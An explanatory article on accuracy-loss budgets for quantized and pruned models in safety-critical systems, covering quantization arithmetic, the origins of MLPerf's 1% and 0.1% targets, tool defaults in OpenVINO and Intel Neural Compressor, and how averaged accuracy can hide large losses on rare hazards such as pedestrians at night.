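# Accuracy-loss budgets for compressed models in safety-critical systems

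## What is an accuracy-loss budget?

An accuracy-loss budget is the largest drop in accuracy that engineers will accept when they replace a machine-learning model, called the reference model, with a compressed version. They set the budget in advance. Compression reduces a model's size or the computing resources it needs to run. The two usual methods are quantization, which stores and computes the model's numbers with fewer bits, and pruning, which removes weights, channels or layers from a trained model. Both change the model's calculations, so they can change its outputs. A common budget is 1% of the reference model's accuracy, and a stricter one is 0.1%.

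Engineers apply such budgets to models in cars, aircraft, robots and medical devices. Many of these are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can kill or injure someone, or seriously damage property or the environment. Whether a model is safety-critical depends on its use, so the same image classifier may be harmless in a photo album but safety-critical in an emergency braking system. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), which describes an industry-wide speed test for trained models, considers giving up 1% of accuracy to halve the cost of owning a system prudent for identifying cat photos but risky for detecting pedestrians from a self-driving car.

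### Why engineers compress models

A neural network consists largely of weights, numbers that multiply the input data as it passes through the network's layers. A large model has billions of them, and the computer on board a vehicle or robot must store them all. In *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026), Chen, Chamadol and colleagues compressed a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Compression to about 2 bits per weight cut its stored weights from 6.47 to 1.58 gigabytes. Very small drones have far less memory. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) describes processors with 64 kilobytes of fast working memory and 512 kilobytes of slower memory.

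Moving a model's weights can be a tighter limit than storing them. In April 2026 Elon Musk conceded that an older Tesla computer, Hardware 3, cannot support unsupervised driving, and called memory bandwidth the "chokepoint", according to Futurism's *Elon Musk Admits He Lied to Tesla Customers' Faces for Years*. Two months later Tesla began sending those cars a reduced version of its newer driving software, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 'Lite' Release Notes* (2026). Tesla made the reduced version by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another.

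Power is another constraint, most obviously in battery-powered devices such as drones and wearable heart monitors. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a driving model called UniAD used 27.9 joules per camera frame with one module removed and the software tuned to the graphics processor. Quantizing the whole network to 8 bits reduced that to 18.6 joules.

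Then there is time. A car keeps moving while its model computes, so the answer always describes a slightly earlier world. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) made this delay part of the test itself, by scoring a vision system on the state of the world at every instant, whether or not it had finished the previous frame. The effect on braking is simple to calculate. For a car at speed v with maximum deceleration a and a delay L between sensing and action, the stopping distance is

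d = v²/(2a) + vL.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and decelerating at 8 metres per second squared takes 25 metres to brake, and every 100 milliseconds of delay adds 2 metres. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, started from this formula and added delays to a simulated car. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car collided in 0–25% of runs, depending on the configuration. At 200 milliseconds, it collided in 83–100%. Each configuration had only 12 runs, so the percentages are coarse, but the increase is too large to be explained by the small number of runs.

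A slow model can be unsafe even if every answer is correct for the frame it received. Ji and colleagues found an example in UniAD, where one module predicts which areas around the car other objects will occupy. When it predicts a collision, UniAD runs a further calculation that takes more than 150 milliseconds. Removing the module raised the simulated driving score from 30.7 to 35.9. This score combines route completion with penalties for infractions.

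Fewer weights do not guarantee a faster system, though. *Before Parc Fermé* (2026) prunes language models that help to drive a small robotic vehicle. Removing 20% of one model doubled its response time from about 4.1 to 8.2 seconds. Pruning can change how much text a language model writes, and a longer answer takes longer to produce. Any speed gain used to justify a loss of accuracy needs to be measured on the actual device.

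### How quantization and pruning work

Networks commonly leave training with weights stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can express very fine differences. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values. Quantization in effect lays a ruler with that many evenly spaced marks over the range of the weights, and moves each weight to the nearest mark. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, wrote the relation as

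r = S(q − Z),

where r is the real number and q the stored integer. S, the scale, is the distance between neighbouring marks. Z, the zero-point, is the integer that stands for zero.

*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) gives an example with a scale of 10.8/127, or about 0.085. This scale suits weights whose largest magnitude is 10.8, with integers from −127 to 127 and Z equal to zero. Four such weights would be quantized as follows.

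| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Size of rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.80 | 127.00 | 127 | 10.800 | 0.000 |
| −4.50 | −52.92 | −53 | −4.507 | 0.007 |
| 0.37 | 4.35 | 4 | 0.340 | 0.030 |
| 0.03 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.030 |

The weights now take a quarter of the memory, and the processor can multiply integers, which simple hardware does more efficiently. No error exceeds half a step, about 0.043. That is trivial for the large weights, but the smallest one, 0.03, has been rounded to zero. This happened because the outlier, 10.8, increased the scale used for all the weights. Without it, the scale would be 4.5/127, or 0.035, and the weight of 0.03 would be rounded to 0.035. Jacob and colleagues listed outliers among the common reasons why simple quantization fails. They also listed layers whose channels (separate output signals) share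 one scale even though their weight ranges differ more than a hundredfold. A usual remedy is to give each channel its own scale.

Rounding errors also accumulate as each layer passes its slightly wrong outputs to the next. *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025) explains that the accumulated error can make the final classification wrong. Borderline inputs are more vulnerable to this than inputs the reference model classified by a wide margin, which usually keep their classification.

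The weights are known before the model runs, but the activations, the intermediate values that pass between layers, depend on the input. To choose scales for them, engineers run a sample of typical inputs through the model and record the ranges that occur. This sample, called the calibration data, is often small. Ji and colleagues used 256 simulated driving frames, and *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation with Optimized RetinaNet Architectures for Embedded Automotive Systems* (2026) describes a car vision model calibrated on 512 training images. Calibration sets the scales without retraining the model. *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* (2025) calls it a "gradient-free process", whereas training uses gradients to improve the weights.

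Some quantizers also use calibration data to decide where rounding error will do the least damage, and a poor sample can lead them to round the wrong weights coarsely. Suppose a layer computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is close to zero throughout the calibration data. Coarse rounding of w₂ then seems harmless. If w₂ goes from 0.37 to 0.34, an x₂ of 0.01 produces an error of 0.0003, but an x₂ of 5 produces one of 0.15. Chen and colleagues traced failures of 2-bit robot models partly to this mechanism. They had calibrated on human demonstrations, but the compressed model moved slightly differently and reached positions that no demonstration contained, where the rounding caused larger errors. When they added data from the compressed model's own attempts, the output error in such positions fell in 427 of 432 layers.

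Structured pruning removes whole channels from a layer, along with every weight in the next layer that reads them. For example, a layer with three inputs and four channels might have the weights (0.9, −0.4, 0.7), (0.05, 0.02, −0.03), (−0.6, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.1, 0.3). The absolute values in each channel add up to 2.0, 0.1, 1.5 and 0.6, so structured pruning would remove the second channel. The next layer would then lose a signal of only 0.06 for the input (1, 2, 1), but 0.42 for the input (1, 20, 1). Small weights are therefore a fair guide to low importance only while the inputs stay in their ordinary range. Unstructured pruning instead sets individual small weights to zero wherever they are. This can reduce accuracy less, but it leaves a scattered pattern that most embedded processors cannot exploit, which is why *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* reports a preference for removing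 whole channels.

After compressing a trained model, engineers may stop there or train it further to recover accuracy. *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation with Optimized RetinaNet Architectures for Embedded Automotive Systems* describes a car vision model that had 40% of its channels removed and was then trained for 15 more passes over the data. In quantization, the first approach is called post-training quantization and needs only the trained model and, usually, some calibration data. The second, quantization-aware training, simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. Jacob and colleagues found that post-training quantization works well enough for large models but significantly reduces the accuracy of small ones, which embedded devices tend to need. Retraining also moves the weights away from those of the reference model, so safety evidence gathered on that model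 carries over less readily, even if accuracy recovers fully.

### Absolute and relative loss

Write A0 for the accuracy of the reference model and Ac for that of the compressed model, both measured on the same test set. An absolute budget B limits the difference in percentage points:

A0 − Ac ≤ B.

A relative budget b limits the loss as a share of the starting accuracy:

Ac ≥ (1 − b)A0.

"No more than 1% loss" could be an absolute budget (one percentage point) or a relative one (1% of the original score). The two are nearly the same for an accurate classifier, since 1% of 99% is 0.99 points, but they differ more when the starting score is lower. On a robot benchmark, one of Chen and colleagues' compressed models succeeded in 60.4% of attempts, against 61.8% for its reference model. The drop is 1.4 points, or 2.3% in relative terms, so the model would meet an absolute budget of 2 points but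 fail a relative budget of 2%.

Neither form limits the growth in errors, which is what matters to someone in front of the car. The image classifier in Reddi and colleagues' benchmark has an accuracy of 76.46%, and a relative budget of 1% lets it fall to 75.70%. Its error rate then rises from 23.54% to 24.30%, an increase of about 3%. The same budget can allow a much larger percentage increase in errors when the original model is more accurate.

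| Reference accuracy | Accuracy after a 1% relative loss | Error rate before | Error rate after | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76.46% | 75.70% | 23.54% | 24.30% | 1.03 |
| 90% | 89.10% | 10% | 10.90% | 1.09 |
| 99% | 98.01% | 1% | 1.99% | 1.99 |
| 99.9% | 98.90% | 0.1% | 1.10% | 11 |

In general, the errors grow by a factor of 1 + bA0/(1 − A0), which increases as the reference model improves. A fixed percentage budget therefore allows the largest proportional increase in errors for the most accurate models, which are the ones engineers would consider good enough for safety-critical work.

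### What the accuracy score counts

Plain accuracy counts all mistakes equally. A pedestrian detector can make two kinds: a miss, when it fails to report a person who is there, and a false alarm, when it reports a person who is not. For example, a test set might have 1,000 images, 100 of which contain a pedestrian. If the reference model makes 2 misses and 18 false alarms, and the compressed model makes 18 misses and 2 false alarms, both are right 98% of the time. The measured loss is zero, which is within any budget, yet the compressed model misses nine times as many people. False alarms can also do harm, for instance when a car brakes hard for nothing and another runs into it, but the two kinds of mistake are rarely equally harmful.

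Detectors that draw boxes around objects need a more elaborate score because they have no fixed set of answers to mark right or wrong. Each predicted box has a confidence value and counts as correct if it overlaps sufficiently with a real object of the same class. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence required to report a box finds more objects but produces more false alarms, so plotting precision against recall at different confidence thresholds gives a curve. Average precision is the area under that curve for one class. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average over all classes and, on some benchmarks, over several required overlaps.

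mAP values are often low, which makes the choice between absolute and relative budgets matter more. Reddi and colleagues report that moving one detector to a version of its software for mobile devices lowered its mAP from 23.1% to 22.3%, because the new software handled overlapping boxes differently. A budget of one point would accept that loss. A relative budget of 1% would reject it more than three times over.

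A compressed model can keep the same mAP and still miss more objects, because mAP depends on the order of the confidence values, while a working system compares each value with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.50 and quantization lowers every confidence value by 0.04, the order and the mAP stay the same. But a pedestrian whom the reference model reported at 0.52 now scores 0.48, and the car does not react. For a safety claim, engineers need the misses and false alarms at the threshold that the product will use, measured separately for different kinds of input, since an average can hide a loss on a rare kind.

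### Three meanings of "negligible"

Engineers often call a loss within the budget "negligible", which conflates three questions: whether the loss is small, whether it is harmless, and whether anyone has shown it to be either.

Once the score and the form of the budget are fixed, determining whether an accuracy loss is small takes only arithmetic, but whether it is harmful depends on what the system does with the mistakes. When Weng and Yun fed their driving model images at three-quarters of the normal scale, the car left its lane about as often as before but ran significantly more red lights, because a traffic light occupies far fewer pixels than a lane marking. Ji and colleagues' full 8-bit version of UniAD ran at 31 frames per second instead of 22, but its driving score fell by 24%. When they quantized only the layers that extract features from the images and left the prediction and planning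 parts at higher precision, they kept most of the speed and the score fell by 6%.

Whether a loss has been shown to be small or harmless depends on the test. Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LiteVLA-Edge*, measured the timing of a 4-bit robot control model at 150.5 milliseconds per cycle, but left its performance on actual tasks to later work. Chen and colleagues tested their compressed model on a physical robot arm, where it succeeded in 58 of 75 trials and the reference model in 59, an observed loss of 1.3 percentage points. If the trials are treated as independent, these results are compatible with anything from a true loss of almost 15 points to a gain of about 12.

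## Where do the usual limits of 1% and 0.1% come from?

The best-documented source of the 1% limit is MLPerf Inference, the speed test for trained models that Reddi and colleagues presented in 2019. A company enters by running a standard model on its own hardware and reporting the speed. Hardware can run faster by computing less precisely, so the organisers also limited how much accuracy an entrant may give up. For almost every model, they required 99% of the accuracy that the reference model reaches with 32-bit numbers, which is a relative budget of 1%. The 0.1% limit appeared in later versions of the test and then in its automotive offshoot.

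### What 8-bit arithmetic could reach

The organisers expected many entrants to compute with 8-bit integers. According to Reddi and colleagues, experience and feasibility studies had shown that a loss of about 1% was "easily achievable without retraining" in that format. The condition matters because the rules ban retraining. Otherwise, a company with a large training team could win by improving the model rather than the hardware, which the test is meant to compare. The rules also ban pruning, so the 1% figure reflects experience with quantization alone.

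Two small networks for phones and embedded devices, the image classifier MobileNet and the detector SSD-MobileNet, which builds on it, could not meet the target without retraining. They lost too much accuracy for the speed test to be representative. The organisers trained new MobileNet weights that tolerate rounding better and widened the budget to 2%, which lets the classifier's accuracy fall from 71.68% to 70.24%. They also provided 8-bit versions of both networks and lowered the detector's target to an mAP of 22.0%. The wider budget reflects the accuracy a small network could keep after rounding, not any finding that its mistakes do less harm.

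Reddi and colleagues consulted users before setting the targets, and their remark about cat photos and pedestrians shows they knew that the right trade-off depends on the application. But the targets barely reflect this. The heavier of the two detection tests uses large images partly because automotive customers wanted them, yet it has the same 99% target as the ordinary photo classifier.

They also treated speed with more statistical care than accuracy. To claim that 99% of queries finish within a time limit, an entrant has to run enough queries to pin down that percentage. Reddi and colleagues calculated the number as

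N = z²p(1 − p)/m²,

where p is the percentage (0.99), m is the error they would tolerate in it (0.0005), and z is about 2.58 for 99% confidence. The result is 262,742 queries. Accuracy has no such calculation behind it. One pass over the test set produces a score, which either reaches the target or does not. For a language model that joined the test in 2026, MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium that runs MLPerf, went a step further. It put each question to the reference model three to eight times to obtain a reliable threshold, such as 82.92% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

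### Stricter and looser tiers

The 0.1% limit entered the general test as an optional second tier. The edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* for edge devices, which run models locally instead of in a data centre, lists targets of both 99% and 99.9% for a network that marks regions in medical images. The same two targets apply to a model that summarises news articles and to one that makes recommendations from click logs, so the tiers were probably not based on how much harm a mistake could cause.

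MLCommons has since loosened the default target for object detection. Up to version 5.1, the edge tests used the RetinaNet detector with a target of 99%. Version 6.0 replaced it with the newer YOLO11, which has two targets (MLCommons, 2026). The default is 95% of the reference score, so the reference mAP of 53.4% may fall to 50.7%. The 99% target, which allows a fall to 52.9%, is now the "high accuracy" option for mission-critical applications. MLCommons says the two targets let vendors show different kinds of optimisation, including aggressive quantization at the lower target. The 1% loss ordinarily allowed in 2019 is now the stricter option, although missing an object is as serious as it was then.

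### The automotive limits

Version 5.0 of the general test included a driving task, in which a model detects vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians from camera images and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. MLCommons set the target at 99.9% "as automotive workloads are safety-critical". No other limit discussed here is justified so directly by safety. Safety is a reason for a strict limit, but it does not explain why MLCommons chose 99.9% rather than 99.5% or 99.99%, which would also have been strict.

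A separate suite for cars followed in 2025. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) sets targets for three models. The table combines these targets with the reference scores from MLCommons' *MLPerf Automotive Benchmarks* to show how far each score may fall. The second score, mIoU (mean intersection over union), measures how well the regions a model marks overlap the true ones.

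| Model | Task | Intended level of automation | Reference score | Target | Largest allowed fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Draw boxes around objects in one camera image | Lower levels | 71.79% mAP | 99.9% | 0.07 points |
| DeepLabv3+ | Label every pixel of one camera image | Lower levels | 92.44% mIoU | 99.9% | 0.09 points |
| BEVFormer-tiny | Locate objects in three dimensions from six cameras | Level 3 or higher | 26.84% mAP | 99% | 0.27 points |

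At level 3 a car drives itself under limited conditions while a human is ready to take over, and from level 4 the system does not rely on a human at all. The model for the most automated cars therefore has the loosest limit. If the limits were based on harm, it would probably have the strictest, because a driver who is already steering can make up for a missed pedestrian more easily than a passenger can.

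Shojaei and colleagues attribute the difference to feasibility. Published low-precision versions of BEVFormer had kept more than 99% of the reference accuracy but less than 99.9%. Earlier work had also shown that convolutional networks, an older family that includes SSD and DeepLabv3+, can be quantized with very little loss of accuracy. The suite bans retraining, as the general test does, so the targets had to be achievable with post-training quantization. If the safety argument for 99.9% had been decisive, it would have applied to BEVFormer too.

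The automotive edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* shows the same three targets and states that the separate rules are the final authority. The documentation with the reference scores also mentions a high-accuracy variant of every test, including BEVFormer's, at 99.9%.

A limit of 0.07 points controls only the accuracy lost to compression, so a poor detector can pass as long as compression makes it hardly any worse. The reference score itself could easily have been several points higher or lower. While preparing SSD, Shojaei and colleagues raised its mAP from 64.83% to 71.41% by adjusting the box sizes and the layers that produce the detections. This gain of 6.6 points is about 90 times the loss that the limit allows. They stopped at 71.41% because a speed test requires a representative model, not necessarily the best one.

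The test images are another weakness. SSD and DeepLabv3+ use a computer-generated data set of 26 scenes, each 34 seconds long, or about 15 minutes of driving in total. Shojaei and colleagues think such images are probably good enough for testing convolutional networks, but they call this an open research question. They also plan to add scores for rare and difficult objects. Few products have been tested against the limits so far. Of the nine entries in the first round, in July 2025, seven ran the uncompressed reference models and only two were optimised versions in the division that enforces the limits.

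### What a benchmark limit is for

MLCommons can reply that its limits exist to make speeds comparable, and that feasibility is a sensible criterion for that purpose. Vendors cannot enter if the accuracy target is out of reach, and if it is too loose, a vendor can rank first with a fast model that is often wrong. MLCommons (2026) described the aim of the general test as "a level playing field for competition" when it announced version 6.0. MLCommons' *MLPerf Automotive* also has a commercial purpose, since carmakers and their suppliers are meant to use the results when they ask chip vendors for information and quotations.

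A carmaker that has chosen a chip in this way still has to compress its own model and test it in its own car. Shojaei and colleagues expect the carmaker to retrain that model with quantized weights to maintain accuracy, but their benchmark's rules forbid such retraining in the test. The benchmark's 99% therefore does not predict the accuracy loss in a finished vehicle.

This is a good defence of the benchmark, but it also means that the limit cannot support a safety claim. A compressed model that keeps 99% of its reference accuracy has met a standard that competing vendors can reach, which does not show that a car using the model will still brake for enough pedestrians. MLCommons blurs this distinction when it recommends the 99% tier for mission-critical applications.

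### How quantization software enforces a limit

Engineers also see the 1% figure as a default setting in their tools. OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained models, offers accuracy-controlled quantization through the Neural Network Compression Framework (NNCF) library. The software searches for a mostly 8-bit model whose accuracy loss stays within a limit called max_drop. In outline, the procedure in OpenVINO's *Quantizing with Accuracy Control* is as follows.

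1. Quantize the whole model to 8 bits, using calibration data to set the scales.
2. Score the reference model and the quantized model on validation data, a set of labelled examples, and calculate the drop.
3. If the drop is too large, rank the layers by how much each contributes to it.
4. Return the most damaging layer to its original precision and score the model again.
5. Repeat step 4 until the drop is smaller than max_drop, or report an error if no version achieves this.

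For example, suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 90.0% and max_drop is one percentage point. The search might go like this.

| Layers at original precision | Accuracy | Drop | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 2.8 points | Restore the worst layer |
| Last layer | 88.3% | 1.7 points | Restore the next worst |
| Last and first layers | 89.2% | 0.8 points | Stop |

Restored layers run more slowly, so the search stops at the first version that passes, even if restoring one more layer would reduce the drop to 0.2 points. The largest acceptable loss in effect becomes the software's target.

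The ranking in step 3 uses only 300 examples by default, and the worked example in OpenVINO's *Quantize Speech Recognition Models with accuracy control using NNCF PTQ API* cuts this to 25 to save time. With 300 images, each image changes the measured accuracy by a third of a percentage point, so the ranking is coarse. The main effect is lost speed, because a bad ranking leads the software to restore more layers than necessary. The software still uses the full validation set to decide when to stop.

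Intel's other tool, Neural Compressor, works in a similar way. The standard method in Intel's *Tuning Strategies* first tries various 8-bit settings. If none is accurate enough, it restores the network's operators (its individual calculations) one at a time to measure the effect of each, then restores them cumulatively in order of impact. After the model has passed, an optional strategy called MSE_V2 quantizes the restored operators again, starting with the least important, until the model no longer meets the limit. This recovers as much speed as the budget allows and leaves the accepted model very close to the limit.

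### The default of 0.01

NNCF's default max_drop is 0.01. OpenVINO's *Quantizing Model with Accuracy Control* shows that NNCF's predecessor had the same default. Neural Compressor 2.x also uses it. OpenVINO and Intel give no reason for the number.

NNCF's default is absolute and Neural Compressor's is relative, although the two look identical. For BEVFormer-tiny, NNCF's would let the score fall by one point, or 3.7%, and Neural Compressor's by only 0.27 points. The effect of an absolute default also depends on the unit of the score. If the engineer's scoring function returns 90 instead of 0.90, a max_drop of 0.01 means a hundredth of a percentage point, and very few compressed models will pass.

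In the newer 3.x versions of Neural Compressor, the search ends when it reaches the accuracy goal or a maximum number of attempts, so a completed search doesn't prove that the model met the goal. The sample code in Intel's *AutoTune* sets the tolerable loss to 0.2, which is twenty times the older default, and engineers who start from the sample need to notice the difference.

Whether a model meets a fixed limit can depend on the chip, so a loss measured on an engineer's workstation may not hold in a car. OpenVINO's *Model Accuracy* gives the losses of various 8-bit models on three Intel processors. The language model bert-base-cased lost 0.11 points on a desktop processor, 1.15 on a server processor and 0.57 on a graphics processor, so it would fail a one-point limit only on the server. DeepLabv3, an image segmentation model, lost 0.44, 0.06 and 0.04 points on the same three processors, so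 it would fail a 0.1-point limit only on the desktop.

*Model Accuracy Tuning*, a guide from the Chinese driving-chip maker Horizon, attaches no percentage to the steps below and leaves customers to decide how much accuracy loss to accept. It advises them to start with 8-bit quantization and check whether the loss meets their expectations. If it does not, they should switch the whole model to 16-bit integers to see the best accuracy they can hope for from mixing the two formats. If that is good enough, they can return most of the model to 8 bits and keep 16 bits for the sensitive parts. Horizon's examples of sensitive parts include the projection of camera images onto a bird's-eye view and the softmax and layernorm operations. Models such as BEVFormer depend on all three, which may be why BEVFormer tolerates quantization less well than the simpler networks.

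### Using the same data to search and to judge

In the simplest case, OpenVINO lets the same data be used for both calibration and validation, and its sample code does this. Under the stricter MLPerf rules, Reddi and colleagues supply a small, fixed calibration set for each model and forbid any optimisation that uses the statistics of the test data.

If engineers test a model on the same examples they used to calibrate it, they cannot detect that the scales cover too narrow a range for other inputs. A car's model calibrated and tested on the same daytime images might produce much larger values in the glare of headlights, and the measured loss would not reflect the resulting errors.

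A separate calibration set removes this problem but leaves another, which comes from the search. The software scores many versions of the model on the same validation data and keeps one that passes, and a version can pass partly by luck. Suppose that every version really loses 1.2 points, slightly more than a limit of one point. Suppose also that the chance selection of validation images gives each measured loss a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A single version then has a 25% chance of measuring below one point. If the software tries ten versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes is

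1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94.

The example exaggerates the effect. Real versions differ in only a few layers and are tested on the same images, so their errors are strongly related, and restoring layers usually does reduce the true loss. But the bias always makes the compressed model look better than it is, because the search stops when the measured loss is low enough. This bias matters more for strict limits. With a limit of 0.1 points, a random error of 0.3 points would be three times the limit.

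The usual remedy is to score the finished model once on a third set of examples that neither the calibration nor the search has used. If the model fails and the engineer goes back to tuning, the third set has become part of the search, and the next test needs new data. This is difficult for rare hazards, because each image of a pedestrian at night can go into only one of the three sets.

### Feasibility, convention and harm

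Most of the benchmark limits are based on feasibility. The MLPerf organisers set the 99% limit, the 98% limit for MobileNet, and the split between 99.9% and 99% in the automotive suite according to what quantization could achieve without retraining. The software defaults appear to rest on convention, since a round number passed from one tool to the next without justification. Harm was considered only in general terms. MLCommons chose a strict target for the driving task in version 5.0 because of it, but did not derive the 99.9% figure from an estimate of injuries.

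Estimating the harm from compression would require knowing how often the system meets a hazard, how many more hazards it would miss after compression, how often a driver or another sensor would catch the mistake, and how serious the remaining accidents would be. The limits described here don't take any of these factors into account.

The basis of a limit also determines when it should change. A limit based on feasibility can tighten as quantization methods improve, or loosen when vendors want to use fewer bits, as the 95% target for YOLO11 illustrates. A limit based on harm should change only if the system's task, surroundings or other safeguards change.

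## How can a small average loss hide a serious failure on a rare hazard?

The accuracy-loss limits in benchmarks and quantization software apply to accuracy averaged over a whole test set. Each kind of input affects that average in proportion to how often it occurs, so a compressed model can fail badly on a rare hazard and still meet a strict limit.

### The weighted-loss identity

A condition is a defined subset of the inputs, such as pedestrians at night, that engineers score separately. Divide a test set into conditions so that every case belongs to exactly one. Let wₖ be the share of cases in condition k, and Lₖ the reference model's accuracy there minus the compressed model's. Each model's aggregate accuracy is the average of its accuracies in the conditions, weighted by these shares. Subtracting one average from the other gives

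A0 − Ac = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ.

Now suppose that the aggregate loss stays within a budget B. If no condition improves, none of the terms is negative, so no single term can exceed B. The loss in a condition with share w can therefore be as large as

B/w,

up to the point where the compressed model gets every case in the condition wrong. If the other conditions improve by an average of g, the possible loss grows to (B + (1 − w)g)/w.

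For example, a test set might contain 100,000 frames, 500 of which show a pedestrian at night. If the reference model detects 450 of these pedestrians and the compressed model detects 250, accuracy on these frames falls by 40 percentage points and the number of missed pedestrians rises from 50 to 250. But these frames make up only 0.5% of the test set, so the average falls by 0.005 × 40 = 0.2 points, well within an absolute budget of one point. Even a model that missed all 500 pedestrians would meet this budget, because losing all 450 detections would lower the average by only 0.45 points.

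Suppose the reference model is right on 95% of all frames in the table, where a frame without a pedestrian counts as correct if the detector reports nobody. A compressed model that must keep 99.9% of that accuracy can still lose 95 correct frames. All 95 could be frames with pedestrians at night, which would lower accuracy in that condition by 19 points and nearly triple the misses, from 50 to 145. Losing 200 detections in that condition would break the limit if nothing else changed. But compression also corrects some of the reference model's mistakes by chance, and 105 extra correct frames elsewhere would bring the model back within the limit.

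| Condition | Frames | Reference model correct | Compressed model correct | Loss in the condition (points) | Contribution to the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, pedestrian | 500 | 450 | 250 | 40.0 | 0.200 |
| Day, pedestrian | 9,500 | 9,120 | 9,139 | −0.2 | −0.019 |
| Night, no pedestrian | 20,000 | 18,230 | 18,246 | −0.08 | −0.016 |
| Day, no pedestrian | 70,000 | 67,200 | 67,270 | −0.1 | −0.070 |
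| All | 100,000 | 95,000 | 94,905 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

Each gain is at most 0.2 points, but together they offset more than half of the damage. Engineers relying on the average alone would need a budget of 0.005 points, or five frames in 100,000, to hold the night loss to one point, and even that budget would fail if accuracy improved in other conditions.

A hazard's share of the data can be even smaller than 0.5%. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, sorted 1,000 frames from a driving data set by brightness and found only two that counted as night. At that share, a budget of 0.1 points would allow a loss of 50 points on night frames. Each condition's weight in the average also depends on how the data were collected. If the recording cars drove mostly by day, night counts for little, even if the finished product will often drive in the dark.

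### Averaging by class

Some scores, such as mean average precision (mAP), give each class of object the same weight, however often it occurs. A drop in accuracy on a rare class therefore lowers the score as much as an equal drop on a common class, but a failure under a rare condition within a class can still have little effect on the score.

In the example, engineers could treat frames with and without pedestrians as two classes and average their accuracies. Accuracy on the 10,000 pedestrian frames falls from 95.70% to 93.89%, while accuracy on the other frames rises from 94.92% to 95.02%. The class average falls by 0.86 points, so the model still meets a one-point budget, even though pedestrians at night now have a weight of 2.5% instead of 0.5%. With ten classes, pedestrians at night would make up 5% of one class that counts for a tenth of the score, so their weight would return to 0.5%.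 Average precision dilutes a rare condition in much the same way, although it does not split into conditions as exactly as plain accuracy does.

### Errors with different consequences

Changing the class weights also leaves all errors within a class with equal weight. Missing a pedestrian on a distant pavement lowers accuracy as much as missing one directly in front of the car.

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem with simulated sensors in 159 traffic scenarios that end in a collision. In one scenario, a car approaching a junction fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 because the car detected most other objects. The researchers also calculated a safety score that weights each missed object by how soon a collision could occur and how severe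 the injuries would be, with the worst miss counting sixteen times as much as an ordinary one. This score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the vehicles converged.

The factor of sixteen is a judgement, and a data set of crashes cannot show how often such cases arise in ordinary driving. Gamerdinger and colleagues also found that the two kinds of score agree in most scenarios but differ where one miss decides the outcome, which is the case that matters for a rare hazard.

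### Hidden stratification

Engineers can miss a condition under which a model performs poorly because nobody recorded which cases belong to it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem as hidden stratification. A data set contains subsets that its labels do not distinguish, and a model may perform much worse on some of them.

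Their clearest example is a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it, was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. When the team labelled the test images for drains, the AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

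About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The score overstated how well the model detected untreated cases, which can be fatal and are where an automatic warning would be most useful.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a smaller gap in a model that detects hip fractures. The model detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. By these figures, cervical fractures made up 13% of the cases but more than half of the roughly 12 misses.

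These models were uncompressed, but an average loss of accuracy weights each group of cases the same way average accuracy does. A hospital that compressed the pneumothorax model and compared only the overall scores would learn little about how accuracy changed for untreated patients.

### Building a per-condition check

The usual remedy is a per-condition check, which tests that the loss stays within a limit in each condition as well as on average. Engineers take the conditions from a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the system could hurt someone, and from the operational design domain, which sets out the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances the system is designed for. They turn a hazard such as "the car fails to brake for a person" into a set of conditions by asking where in the domain it is most likely or most harmful.

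Hüger's method gives each condition a priority proportional to

severity × exposure × overreliance ÷ detectability.

Exposure is how plausible the condition is in the operating domain, and overreliance is the risk that good average results lead people to trust the system too much. GPT-5.5 Thinking, a language model, proposed the conditions, and Hüger reviewed and shortened the list. Pedestrians near or behind vehicles ranked first and night second. Glare received a lower weight partly because it was rare in the 1,000 frames. This weighting has the same weakness as the average, since a condition that is rare in the test data can be common on the road.

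Each condition then needs a rule for which frames belong to it. Hüger had to drop pedestrians at crossings as a condition because simple image measurements could not identify them reliably. Sorting mistakes make the measured loss too small. If only 60% of the frames tagged "pedestrian at night" really show one, and the compressed model loses no accuracy on the rest, a true loss of 40 points is measured as 24.

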